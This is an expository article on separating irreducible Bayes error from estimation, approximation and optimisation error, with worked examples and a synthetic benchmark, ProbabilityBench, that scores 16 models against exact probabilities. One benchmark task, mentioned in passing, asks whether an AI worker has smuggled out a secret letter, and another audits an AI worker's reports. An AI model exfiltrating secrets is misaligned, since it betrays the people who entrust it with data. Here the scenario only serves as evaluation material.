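# Separating finite-sample estimation error from irreducible Bayes error when evaluating predictive models

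## What a model's error consists of

A predictive model takes recorded facts about a case, called inputs, and guesses a label its user does not yet know, such as whether a borrower will default or whether a journal will accept a manuscript. Every such model makes mistakes, and their causes are largely unrelated. Some mistakes occur because the inputs do not fully determine the label. If two borrowers have identical records and only one defaults, no rule that uses only those records can be right about both. Other mistakes occur because the model's builders had too few past cases to learn from, chose a kind of model too simple for the pattern, or stopped the fitting early.

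In classification, the lowest error rate that any predictor can reach from the given inputs is the *Bayes error*, which statisticians call irreducible. A model's error above this rate is its *excess error*, and the part of the excess that comes from having a limited training sample is *estimation error*. A test score combines all of these, so a model that gets 25% of cases wrong could be nearly as good as the inputs allow, or it could be failing to use most of the information in them. Reducing the error would take better inputs in the first case and better learning in the second.

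### The floor and the excess

Suppose that cases, each consisting of an input X and a label Y, are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. A loss function measures how bad a prediction is, given the label. For the error rate, the loss is 1 when the prediction differs from the label and 0 when it matches. A model's *expected loss*, also called its risk, is its average loss over the whole distribution rather than over a collected sample.

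NYU's course slides *Intro & Supervised Learning Framework* (2026) use the standard definition of the Bayes-optimal predictor, which is the function with the lowest expected loss among all possible functions from inputs to predictions, including functions nobody could find. Its expected loss is the *floor*, and for the error rate the floor is the Bayes error. A model's excess error is its expected loss minus the floor, so it can never be negative.

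With two classes, the predictor with the lowest error rate depends only on the *conditional class probability* η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the true probability of label 1 given the model's inputs. That predictor outputs 1 where η(x) is above one half and 0 elsewhere. *Mathematics of Machine Learning* (Rigollet and Weed, 2015) describes it as the classifier that "knows" η.

A small example makes this concrete. Let every case belong to one of three types.

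| Type | Share of cases | η | Best label | Error of the best label | Contribution to the Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The Bayes error is 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.21. More than half of it comes from type B, which makes up less than a third of the cases.

A learner that does not have η must work from examples. Suppose it gets three labelled cases of each type and adopts the majority label for that type. If q is the probability of the less likely label, the learner adopts that label with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³, which is 0.028 for type A, 0.352 for B and 0.104 for C.

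At an input x, answering 1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x) and answering 0 is wrong with probability η(x). The better answer has error min(η, 1 − η), and the worse answer's error is higher by |2η − 1|. Averaging over inputs gives the theorem that Rigollet and Weed prove: the Bayes error is the mean of min(η, 1 − η), and the excess error is the mean of a quantity that equals |2η − 1| where the model gives the worse answer and zero elsewhere.

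Choosing the wrong label for a type raises the error rate on that type by 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C. Multiplying each increase by the type's share and the probability of a wrong majority gives 0.0112 for A, 0.0211 for B and 0.0125 for C, about 0.045 in all, so the learner's expected error is about 0.255. The learner gets type B wrong in more than a third of training sets, but each such mistake adds little error because, with η at 0.6, even the best label is wrong four times in ten. It almost never gets type A wrong, but when it does, its overall excess error rises by 0.4.

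### The same split for predicted probabilities

Many models output a probability q(x) that the label is 1, and evaluators score that probability directly. This changes the form of the floor and the excess, but the argument is nearly the same.

Under squared loss the penalty is (Y − q)². Kakade, in *Introduction and the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, proves the split in a few lines by adding and subtracting the conditional mean, which for labels 0 and 1 is just η. Write Y − q as (Y − η) + (η − q) and square it. The cross term is 2(Y − η)(η − q), and at a fixed input it averages to zero, since Y − η has mean zero there. Two pieces remain:

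expected squared loss = E[η(1 − η)] + E[(q − η)²]

The first piece is the conditional variance of the label, which no choice of q can touch. The second is the squared distance between the reported probability and the true one. The same proof covers any numerical outcome, such as tomorrow's temperature, with the conditional mean in place of η. For the three types the floor is 0.149. (Some authors define the squared loss for probabilities, the Brier score, as a sum over both classes, which doubles the floor and the excess alike.)

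Log loss charges −log q when the label is 1 and −log(1 − q) when it is 0. At a fixed input the expected charge is −η log q − (1 − η) log(1 − q). Put q = η and this becomes the entropy of the label, h(η), which is the floor at that input. Subtract the floor, and what is left is

η log(η/q) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from η, which is zero only when q equals η. So the floor under log loss is the average conditional entropy, 0.670 bits in the example, and the excess is the average KL divergence. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a set of artificial text tasks with known class probabilities, scores models by this divergence because it isolates the log loss that a model could still avoid.

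*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) covers these cases with one formula. A strictly proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the prediction equals the true probabilities. Each such rule corresponds to a convex function G. The floor at an input is −G(η), and the excess is the height of G at η above the tangent drawn at q, which is called a Bregman divergence. The excess is the squared distance when G(η) = −η(1 − η), and KL when G is minus the entropy.

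They list the error rate alongside the others, and their expressions for it are right, but the error rate is not strictly proper, because any q on the correct side of one half minimizes it. Two models on the three types show the consequences. The first is the three-label learner, now reporting (k + 1)/5, where k is how many of its three labels were 1. The formula adds one imaginary label of each class so that the learner never reports 0 or 1, which could make its log loss infinite. The learner still chooses the majority label. The second model reports 0.51 for types A and B and 0.49 for C.

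| Loss | Floor | Excess of the three-label learner | Excess of the timid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.21 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Squared loss | 0.149 | 0.034 | 0.095 |
| Log loss (bits) | 0.670 | 0.122 | 0.313 |

The timid model is perfect by error rate but much worse than the other model by either of the remaining losses. A claim that a model has reached the floor therefore has no definite meaning unless the evaluator names the loss.

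### Splitting the excess

A model can sit above the floor for more than one reason. The usual account starts from a family of models, such as all linear rules or all decision trees of a given depth, and names two of its members. One is the best in the family, the member with the lowest expected loss. The other is the member with the lowest average loss on the training sample, which textbooks call the empirical risk minimiser. The model that someone actually trains may be neither. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, write the excess error as three differences in expected loss:

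- *approximation error*: best in the family minus the floor
- *estimation error*: empirical risk minimiser minus best in the family
- *optimisation error*: trained model minus empirical risk minimiser

The intermediate terms cancel, so the three always add up to the excess, whatever the loss.

In the running example, the learner may assign any label to any type, so its family contains the best predictor and the approximation error is zero. The majority label also minimises errors on the sample, so all of the 0.045 is estimation error.

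Suppose instead that the family contains only two rules, "always 1" and "always 0". The better rule is "always 1", with an error of 0.33, and the approximation error is 0.12. A learner that draws nine random cases and adopts the overall majority picks the wrong rule in about 14% of samples. Each wrong pick raises the error by 0.34, so the average estimation error is roughly 0.048. More cases would shrink the estimation error towards zero but would not change the approximation error.

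Bottou and Bousquet (2007) later added optimisation error, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, because on large problems computing time runs out before data does. They argued, according to the summary in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025), that a rough fit to all the data can beat a precise fit to part of it when computation is the limit. A crude case in the example is a learner that has three labels per type but stops after reading the first. Its excess is 0.088, of which 0.045 is estimation error and 0.043 is optimisation error.

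Optimisation error can be negative, as Rosenberg (2018) points out in *Excess Risk Decomposition*, so the name is a little misleading. It measures the effect of departing from the minimum on the training sample, which sometimes lowers the expected error on new data. For example, under squared loss the empirical risk minimiser reports the raw share k/3 and has an expected excess of 0.050. The learner that reports (k + 1)/5 has an expected excess of 0.034, so its optimisation error is −0.016.

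Rosenberg also works through a larger example. Points fall uniformly on a square, and each is orange with probability 0.9 on one side of the diagonal and 0.1 on the other, so the Bayes error is 0.1. The models are decision trees, which split the square by cuts parallel to its sides and can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase, though deeper trees can make the steps finer. Because Rosenberg knows the distribution, he can calculate the lowest possible error at each depth and subtract it from the error of trees he fitted to samples.

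| Tree depth | Training examples | Approximation error | Estimation plus optimisation error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.050 | 0.026 | 0.176 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.144 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.148 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 0.002 | 0.061 | 0.162 |
| 8 | 2,048 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.146 |
| 8 | 8,192 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.121 |

Some sums are off by 0.001 because of rounding. At 1,024 examples the depth-four tree has the lowest error, although its family is far from the best available. With eight times as much data, the depth-eight tree has the lowest error in the table and loses most of its earlier excess error. The depth-three and depth-eight trees had similar error rates at 1,024 examples (0.176 and 0.162), but only the depth-eight tree was short of data.

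The combined figure in the table is lower at depth four than at depth three, although in textbook accounts estimation error grows with the size of the family. The margins on the two figures are about 0.005, so chance could explain much of the gap. Optimisation error could also explain much of it, but Rosenberg does not measure it separately. Nobody can do so for most flexible models, because nobody knows how to find the empirical risk minimiser.

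### Two samples, two errors

"Finite-sample error" can mean two unrelated things, and people who use the phrase do not always say which. It can mean the estimation error above, which comes from the limited training sample and is a property of the model regardless of the test set. It can also mean *test-sampling error*, a measurement error that comes from the limited test set and equals the difference between a model's score on the test cases at hand and its expected score.

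Estimation error is never negative, and it varies from one training sample to the next. In the three-type example, 56% of training sets lead the learner to the best possible predictor, which has no excess error. With another 31%, the learner is wrong only about type B and has an excess of 0.06. The average excess over all training sets is 0.045. Even an optimal learner, which uses the same examples perfectly, would usually have some excess. Test-sampling error can be positive or negative, and it averages to zero for a model fixed beforehand. The best predictor makes 21 errors on average in 100 fresh cases, but 15 or 27 would not be unusual, and 15 errors would put its measured error rate well below the Bayes error. Adding test cases narrows that spread but does not improve the model.

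An evaluator who knows the true probabilities can remove the effect of chance in the labels from the score. *Realised accuracy* is agreement with the labels in the test set. *Expected accuracy* is the average true probability of the labels that the model chose, and it cannot exceed what the best predictor gets on the same inputs. In one task from Dai and colleagues, the model must judge from a file name and a few other details whether an AI worker has smuggled out a secret letter. One automatically written program made the same choice as the best predictor on all 500 test cases, so its expected accuracy was the maximum, 98.1%. Its realised accuracy was 97.8%, and the 0.3-point difference was due to chance in the labels. Expected accuracy still depends on which inputs are in the test set, so it removes only part of the test-sampling error.

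### Why this is not bias and variance

In the split above, approximation error corresponds loosely to bias and estimation error to variance, but the pairs are not the same. Many textbooks suggest that they are. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, say that statisticians call estimation error the variance and approximation error the bias. The NYU slides present the match as "very rough intuition". *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) is more careful and describes the pairs as similar in quality but distinct.

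The bias–variance decomposition imagines training the same kind of model on many samples and averaging the results. Under squared loss, bias is the squared distance between the average prediction and the true conditional mean, and variance is the spread of individual predictions around their average. Brown and Ali proved how the two decompositions connect, for squared loss, log loss and the rest of the Bregman family. Estimation error breaks into two pieces, one on each side:

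- bias = approximation error + estimation bias
- variance = optimisation error + estimation variance

Estimation bias is the expected loss of the averaged model minus that of the best model in the family. Estimation variance is the average amount by which the empirical risk minimiser does worse than the averaged model.

The learner that reports (k + 1)/5 has bias but no approximation error, because its family can express any three probabilities. Its average report for type A is 0.74, against a true probability of 0.9, because the imaginary labels pull every report towards one half. This pull fades with enough labels. The learner's squared-loss excess of 0.034 consists of 0.016 from bias and 0.018 from variance. Someone who equated bias with approximation error would wrongly look for a richer family.

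The opposite mistake is to conclude from zero bias that the model family is rich enough. Estimation bias can be negative and offset the approximation error, because an average of models need not belong to their family. Brown and Ali illustrate this with stumps, trees that make a single cut. The average of two stumps with cuts in different places has two steps, which no single stump can match, and it may fit better than any stump. In their experiment with regression trees on artificial data, the bias fell to zero beyond depth six while the approximation error stayed above zero.

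The bias–variance decomposition and the split into approximation, estimation and optimisation error coincide in some cases. Brown and Ali give the example of ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a straight line. The comparison hardly applies to the error rate, because the usual bias–variance formula fails there, while the other split holds for any loss.

### The floor depends on the inputs and the loss

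Bayes error is irreducible only for a particular set of inputs and a particular loss, and changing either can change its value.

Suppose the label Y is the majority value of three fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1. Y can be predicted perfectly from all three bits, so the irreducible error is zero under every loss. If one bit is hidden, the two visible bits agree half the time and determine Y. The other half of the time they differ, and Y equals the hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The Bayes error is therefore ½ × ½ = 0.25, and the conditional entropy is ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits.

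If a second bit is hidden, Y matches the one visible bit unless both hidden bits differ from it, which happens a quarter of the time. The Bayes error is still 0.25, but the entropy of Y given the visible bit rises to h(0.25), or 0.81 bits.

The second bit therefore lowers the best achievable log loss by 0.31 bits but doesn't lower the best achievable error rate. If the first bit is 1, for example, η is 0.75 and the best answer is 1. Seeing the second bit moves η to 1 or 0.5, which changes how sure one should be, but no answer does better than 1 in either case. In general, an added input lowers the Bayes error only if it makes a different answer strictly better for some cases, while it lowers the entropy floor whenever it changes η at all.

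Which task is harder can therefore depend on the loss. Dai and colleagues calculate both floors for every task in their benchmark. At medium difficulty, their peer-review task, predicting whether a committee will accept a paper, has a Bayes error of 0.091 and a conditional entropy of 0.280 bits. The file-name task has a lower Bayes error, 0.074, but a higher entropy, 0.317 bits. An input with η at one half contributes 2 bits of entropy for each unit of Bayes error, and this ratio rises as η moves towards 0 or 1. The order reverses because the file-name task spreads moderate uncertainty over many inputs, while more of the peer-review task's uncertainty comes from inputs with η close to one half.

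Recording more about each case may lower the Bayes error. In the running example, type B has η = 0.6. If some unrecorded fact separates the 60% of type B cases with label 1 from the rest, recording it would remove type B's contribution and bring the Bayes error down from 0.21 to 0.09. If something like a coin toss decides each case, no record would help. Both situations produce identical data on types and labels, so no analysis of those data can tell them apart, however large the sample.

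The designer of an artificial task can set the two amounts separately. In the peer-review task, acceptance depends on eight qualities of the paper plus a random adjustment, which is nonzero in 28% of cases and never appears in the inputs. Dai and colleagues calculated the Bayes error with and without this adjustment.

| Qualities shown | No random adjustment | With random adjustment |
|---|---|---|
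| All eight | 0 | 0.034 |
| All but novelty | 0.075 | 0.091 |
| All but novelty and technical validity | 0.092 | 0.109 |

The error in the left column comes entirely from missing information. The 0.034 at the top right remains even when the model has every recorded quality. Hiding novelty alone produces an error of 0.075 and the random adjustment alone produces 0.034, but together they produce 0.091, less than their sum of 0.109. This is because some of the adjustments fall on papers whose outcome was already uncertain without the novelty rating, and they add less error there. The Bayes error therefore has no unique division into a missing-information part and a random part. The adjustment accounts for 0.016 if novelty is counted first, but 0.034 if the adjustment is.

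What counts as random depends on what the inputs can include. In this benchmark, the label is a fixed function of the complete hidden state, which includes the adjustment, so someone who could see that whole state would never be wrong. The adjustment counts as random only because no version of the inputs contains it. With real data, the same judgement depends on what people could practicably record, and an error floor that looked final may drop when someone thinks of something new to measure.

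## Building a test whose best possible error is known

In most real data, each input occurs once, with one label, and we can learn very little about η from a single label. A borrower who defaulted might have had a 90% chance of defaulting or a 10% chance. If we invent the task ourselves, we can calculate η from the distribution we chose to generate the cases.

Statisticians have long built such tests from Gaussian distributions. If two equally common classes have bell curves of the same width whose centres are d standard deviations apart, the best rule puts the boundary halfway between the centres, and the Bayes error is 1 − Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At d = 2 that is 0.159. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, made these tests look more like real data. They proved that an invertible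 transformation of the inputs leaves the Bayes error unchanged, then trained invertible neural networks to turn Gaussian points into pictures resembling handwritten digits and clothing. The pictures therefore have the same Bayes error as the points. Strong image classifiers came close to this error rate on the easier versions but were well above it on the harder ones.

Neither kind of test includes text for a language model to read. ProbabilityBench, which Dai and colleagues released in October 2026, uses a different method to get exact probabilities for written cases.

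### From hidden factors to an exact probability

The designer of a ProbabilityBench task, or "world", works in four steps.

1. Draw a hidden state z from a distribution P(z) that the designer has written down in full. The state is a list of factors, each with finitely many possible values.
2. Apply a fixed rule g to get the label, y = g(z). Any luck is already one of the factors in z.
3. Apply a second fixed function φ, which keeps some of the factors and drops the rest. The result, x = φ(z), is what the model sees.
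4. For each x, add up the probabilities of all the hidden states that could have produced it.

Many hidden states lead to the same x, sometimes with different labels, so the exact probability is a ratio of two sums:

η(x) = [sum of P(z) over states with φ(z) = x and g(z) = 1] ÷ [sum of P(z) over states with φ(z) = x]

The Bayes error is also a finite sum here:

Bayes error = sum over all x of P(x) · min(η(x), 1 − η(x))

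No sampled labels enter either formula, so neither result has a margin of error.

### The peer-review world

The task in this world is to predict whether a committee will accept a paper. The paper is theoretical, empirical or applied, with equal probability, and has eight qualities, each at level 0, 1 or 2. Most qualities take the three levels with probabilities 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25. Technical validity tends to be higher (0.15, 0.35 and 0.50), and some other qualities depend on it. For example, evidence is strong in 38% of technically sound papers but in only 2% of papers with a serious flaw.

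The rule multiplies each level by a weight that depends on the type of paper, then adds the results. A paper gets a bonus of 0.6 if its evidence and comparisons are both at the top level, and another 0.6 if its validity and robustness both are. The last term is the random adjustment, a whole number from −5 to 5. It is 0 with probability 0.72, −1 or +1 with probability 0.09 each, and values further from 0 are less likely. Dai and colleagues included it because independent committees have disagreed about the same papers. The committee accepts a paper if its total is at least 11.5 and it has no serious validity flaw.

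One of their example papers, a theoretical one, shows how the calculation goes.

| Quality | Assessment | Level | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical validity | sound | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Supporting evidence | 3.8 out of 5 | 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Novelty | incremental | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Problem significance | narrow | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Writing clarity | 3.9 out of 5 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Reproducibility | partial | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
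| Comparison quality | partly controlled | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Robustness | mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The paper earns neither bonus, so its score is 12.0. It passes unless the adjustment is −1 or lower, which has probability 0.14, so η is 0.86.

Now suppose the model's input omits novelty. The remaining facts fit any of the three novelty levels, which give scores of 12.0, 13.7 and 15.4 and acceptance probabilities of 0.860, 0.980 and 0.995. Averaging the probabilities with weights of 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25 gives η = 0.926.

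Hiding technical validity as well requires updating its probabilities, because the visible facts carry some information about it. Given the strong evidence, the probability of a serious flaw drops from 0.15 to 0.011, and the probability that the argument is sound rises from 0.50 to 0.722. Averaging over every combination of novelty, validity and adjustment gives η = 0.800.

Hiding novelty makes this paper look more likely to be accepted, because novelty was one of its weaknesses, and "accept" remains the best answer throughout. For other papers the missing fact would have changed the best answer, so the Bayes error of the whole world rises each time a fact is hidden. A computer can calculate that error by going through all 216,513 hidden states.

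The credit-risk world has the same structure. A company's sector and the state of the economy are always visible, and eight factors describe its finances. The company defaults if its cash generation, cash buffer, refinancing and a random adjustment add up to less than its debt service and the principal due. Some factors interact; for example, dependence on a few large customers reduces cash generation in a contraction. The third world, a safety audit of an AI worker's reports, also has an exact probability for every case.

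| World | Facts withheld | Bayes error | Conditional entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | none | 0.034 | 0.165 |
| Peer review | novelty | 0.091 | 0.280 |
| Peer review | novelty, technical validity | 0.109 | 0.361 |
| Credit risk | none | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Credit risk | cash buffer | 0.108 | 0.305 |
| Credit risk | cash buffer, principal due | 0.167 | 0.538 |

These floors are easier to interpret when compared with the error of a constant answer. The committee accepts 24.1% of papers and 21.1% of companies default, so "always reject" has an error of 0.241 and "never defaults" an error of 0.211. With two facts withheld, the best possible credit model improves on the constant answer by only 0.044, so an evaluator who did not know the floor could easily mistake a nearly optimal model for a useless one.

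### Turning a case into text

So far η has been defined given a list of facts, but a language model reads a memo, and the memo's wording can change what a reader can infer. Dai and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the probability given the text is the same as the probability given the facts.

- The text adds nothing about the outcome. Whatever writes it may use only the visible facts, plus at most something unrelated to the case, such as a serial number that selects between phrasings.
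- The text loses none of the visible facts, so a reader could recover every one of them from the memo.

The first condition means that, once x is known, the rest of the memo T gives no further information about the label. The second means that x can be recovered from T. Together they imply that P(Y | T) = P(Y | x). The invertible transformations used by Theisen and colleagues play the same role for images.

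The ProbabilityBench memos meet both conditions because a program writes them from a template, with one fixed phrase for each category and a fixed slot for each number. The phrases are all different, and none occurs inside another, so a second program can recover the facts from the text. Each memo also includes eight irrelevant details, such as the submission month and the number of figures, which cancel out of the formula for η and which the models have to learn to ignore.

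Templates make for stiff, repetitive prose. A language model could write more natural memos, but it might break either condition.

Text that a language model writes to fit a given label can give the label away. Proebsting (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had three language models recreate part of a well-known dataset in which the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models wrote the second sentence to fit a given label. Classifiers that saw only this second sentence should have had little information about the label, but they got 86–96% of the labels right. Human writers leave such clues too, though apparently weaker ones. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a classifier trained on human-written sentences scored 0.88 on GPT-4's sentences and only 0.72 on new human ones. *Data Generation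 Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) reports that a model asked to write a question with the answer "false" tended to use words like "only", which is one such clue.

In all these cases the writer knew the label. A designer can meet the first condition fairly easily by having a model write the memos from only the visible facts, because then even slanted prose cannot reveal anything more about the outcome. The condition would fail again if someone later discarded some of the memos using a test that depended on the outcome.

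The second condition is harder to maintain. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to turn short lists of facts into sentences, and used another language model to find the errors. The large models omitted a fact in at most 0.5% of their texts and added an unsupported one in at most 0.7%. The small models omitted facts in 7–10% of texts and added unsupported ones in 4–13%. One model was given a deliberately false date of 2013 for a battle and replaced it with the true date, 1620, despite instructions to keep every value.

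Those figures include texts in Upper Sorbian, which the small models wrote very badly, so the rates for English are probably lower. But Kochelka and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as the lists grew, and the lists had at most nine entries, while a peer-review memo has seventeen.

Even one omission can make the answer key wrong. If a writer left out the sentence on technical validity in the example above, the correct probability for a reader would be 0.635, but the answer key would still contain 0.860. A model that correctly answered 0.635 would lose marks.

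### Comparing 16 models with the true probabilities

Dai and colleagues tested 16 models on memos at the middle level of hiding, where the peer-review memos omit novelty and the credit memos omit the cash buffer. Each prompt contained 25 example memos with their outcomes but not the true probabilities. The models reported a probability for each of 900 new cases per world, in three batches of 300.

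Half of the models were ordinary language models, which write their answers as text. The other half were *decision models*, which read text but return numbers, such as the probability that a statement is true (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) announced the first of these, Jev, and described a training method aimed at "calibrated decisions". Software is meant to act on these numbers directly, so their accuracy matters.

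The score was the average KL divergence of the reported probability from the true one. Its advantages over ordinary log loss are that it excludes the irreducible error and does not depend on which outcomes happened to occur.

For the paper with η = 0.86, suppose one model reports 0.86 and another reports 0.99. If the committee accepts the paper, the log loss is 0.151 nats for the first model and 0.010 for the second. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.) The overconfident model therefore has the lower log loss 86% of the time. The KL divergence is zero for the first model and 0.248 nats for the second, whatever the committee decides. Averaged over enough cases, log loss would rank the two models correctly, but a few hundred cases may not be enough to separate models that are close.

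KL divergence can also reveal a weakness that calibration misses. When a calibrated model gives events a 30% probability, they happen 30% of the time. A model that reports 0.241 for every paper is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling papers apart. Its KL divergence at the middle level of the peer-review world is 0.36 nats, compared with an average of 0.203 for Jev in a related run with 50 examples.

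GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in credit risk and the safety audit. Both are ordinary language models and cost far more than the decision models. Terra's list price was $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Perplexity Decider, the cheapest model in every world, charged 2 cents per million input tokens and nothing for output. Dai and colleagues also listed the models in each world that no rival beat on both price and accuracy. Ten of the fourteen entries across the three worlds were decision models.

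The ranking of the models is less certain than the answer key. Dai and colleagues do not claim that the differences between the leading models are statistically significant. They also ran Terra and Sonnet with moderate reasoning but turned reasoning off for four of the cheaper language models, so the comparison partly reflects those settings. And because a wrong answer of exactly 0 or 1 would have an infinite divergence, they limited all answers to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. This changed about 3% of the answers, most of them from DeepSeek V4 Flash, so its score depends more than the others on the choice of limits.

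Not every test with generated cases allows this kind of scoring. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on tasks such as sorting customer requests, where a written policy determines the label. When the researchers deleted the line about the customer's tier, two priority levels became equally valid, yet Jev still put an average of 0.89 of its probability on one level, which is plainly too confident. But the cases come without exact probabilities, so the researchers could not work out how much of Jev's log loss was avoidable.

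The 25 examples in each ProbabilityBench prompt are too few to determine a rule with eight weights for each type of paper, so even an optimal learner would have some divergence. The comparison of the 16 models does not show how much divergence an optimal learner would have.

### The objection from realism

Knowing the floor exactly requires an artificial task, and many researchers doubt that results on artificial tasks carry over to real ones. In *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) objected that researchers had checked the theory behind methods for estimating the Bayes error only on simple synthetic data, often Gaussian and with few dimensions. They argue that on such data one can usually find settings that bring an estimator close to the right answer, so it is unlikely to fail the test. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*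 (2025) adds that researchers often make up oversimplified rules for their simulations, and that the resulting studies tend to favour new methods.

Some evidence suggests that rankings on synthetic data carry over only partly to real data. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (2026) compared methods for estimating treatment effects on both partly simulated and real data. Several methods near the top on the partly simulated data were far from the top on the real data, and the simulations could favour methods whose assumptions matched how the data were generated. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) found better agreement when it tested language models on 20 kinds of work activity. The rank correlation between synthetic and real test results averaged 0.67, which is high enough to tell strong models from weak ones but not to choose between two that perform similarly.

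ProbabilityBench is richer than a pair of bell curves because it has interacting factors and irrelevant details, but it is open to the same objection. The memos already contain the hard judgements, such as whether the technical argument is sound, which a real reviewer would have to make by reading the paper. Dai and colleagues also chose the weights themselves, giving novelty 0.9 out of 10 in an applied paper. A model that had learned from real conferences to give novelty more weight would do worse here, even though it knew more about real committees. The best model in peer review was not the best in credit risk, which the same people built in the same way, so there is little reason to expect the ranking to hold for actual manuscripts or loans.

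Dai and colleagues justify their worlds differently, as a way to test evaluation methods before relying on them where the truth is unavailable. The objection has much less force against this use. On real data nobody can check an estimate of the Bayes error against the right answer, so a faulty method can stay in use for years. In these worlds, two standard estimators often gave ranges that lay entirely above the true Bayes error, even with 4,000 cases. Some of that failure may come from peculiarities of the worlds, but it gives anyone using the same estimators on similar tables of real data a specific reason to worry. A good result would be weaker evidence that a method is reliable, since real data may contain difficulties the designers didn't think to include.

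More worlds with different rules would help with both problems, because a failure or success that recurred in all of them would be hard to attribute to one designer's choices. There are three so far, and Dai and colleagues report that even these took a lot of manual design and checking.

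## Separating a learner's faults from what its examples could not show

Dai and colleagues scored models by their distance from the true probability. This is the right measure for someone deciding whether to rely on a model's answers, because a wrong probability does the same harm whatever caused it. But it is an unfair measure of how well a model learns from 25 examples, because it penalizes the model for lacking information that the examples didn't contain.

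A fairer comparison uses an *optimal learner*. This is a predictor that knows the process that generates the tasks, has seen the same n examples as the model and uses them perfectly. It does not know the rule behind the particular task. A model's expected loss then has three parts:

- the *floor*, which is the expected loss of a predictor that knows the rule
- the *unavoidable learning error*, which is the optimal learner's expected loss minus the floor
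- the model's *shortfall*, which is its expected loss minus the optimal learner's

More examples reduce the unavoidable learning error, while the shortfall is the only part that a better learner could remove without any new information.

### Ten flips of an unknown coin

Suppose a machine makes coins, and each coin's probability of heads, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A learner sees ten flips of one coin and reports a probability q that the next flip will be heads. The loss is the squared difference between q and the outcome, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

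A predictor given θ predicts θ and has an expected loss of θ(1 − θ). The average of this loss over the machine's coins is E[θ] − E[θ²] = 1/2 − 1/3, so the lowest possible average loss is 1/6.

The excess above the floor is the average of (q − θ)², as in the earlier derivation for squared loss. The best report is therefore the mean of θ given the flips, which after k heads in n flips is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With three flips this is (k + 1)/5, the formula that the three-label learner used in the example with types A, B and C. What remains is the variance of θ given the flips. On average, this equals the variance of θ before any flips, 1/12, minus the variance of the optimal learner's reports. Each count k from 0 to n is equally likely here, so k has variance n(n + 2)/12 and the reports have variance n/(12(n + 2)). The subtraction leaves

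unavoidable learning error = 1/12 − n/(12(n + 2)) = 1/(6(n + 2))

which is 1/72, or about 0.0139, after ten flips.

A model that reports the raw frequency k/n has an expected squared distance from θ of θ(1 − θ)/n, which averages 1/(6n), or 1/60 for ten flips. The model's shortfall is 1/60 − 1/72 = 1/360, about 0.0028.

| Flips seen | Floor | Unavoidable learning error | Shortfall of the raw frequency |
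|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1667 | 0.0556 | 0.1111 |
| 10 | 0.1667 | 0.0139 | 0.0028 |
| 100 | 0.1667 | 0.0016 | 0.00003 |

At ten flips, no learner could avoid five sixths of the raw frequency's excess error. The usual split into approximation, estimation and optimisation error would not show this, because it counts the whole excess of 1/60 as estimation error. The raw frequency has no optimisation error because it minimises squared loss on the sample, and no approximation error because its family contains every possible probability.

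The learning error is unavoidable only on average over the machine's coins. On a coin with two heads, the raw frequency is exactly right, while the optimal learner estimates 11/12 after ten flips. The raw frequency has the lower expected loss whenever θ is below 0.14 or above 0.86, which is true of about 28% of the coins. An evaluator who tries only a few tasks may well see a model beat the optimal learner.

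The shortfall also depends on the loss. Under log loss, the raw frequency has an infinite shortfall because it assigns tails zero probability after ten heads in a row. The optimal learner is only 0.039 nats above the floor.

### Two versions for models that learn from a prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Two groups have worked out how to separate the model's own errors from those due to the limits of its examples in this setting, one under log loss and the other under squared loss.

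Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, consider a learner that predicts a sequence one item at a time. An unknown θ, drawn from a known distribution, governs the sequence. Let H_T stand for the first T items. They prove that the optimal learner's average log loss is

entropy(H_T | θ)/T + I(H_T; θ)/T

where I(H_T; θ) is the mutual information, the average amount that the sequence reveals about θ. The entropy term is the floor, and the information term is the unavoidable learning error.

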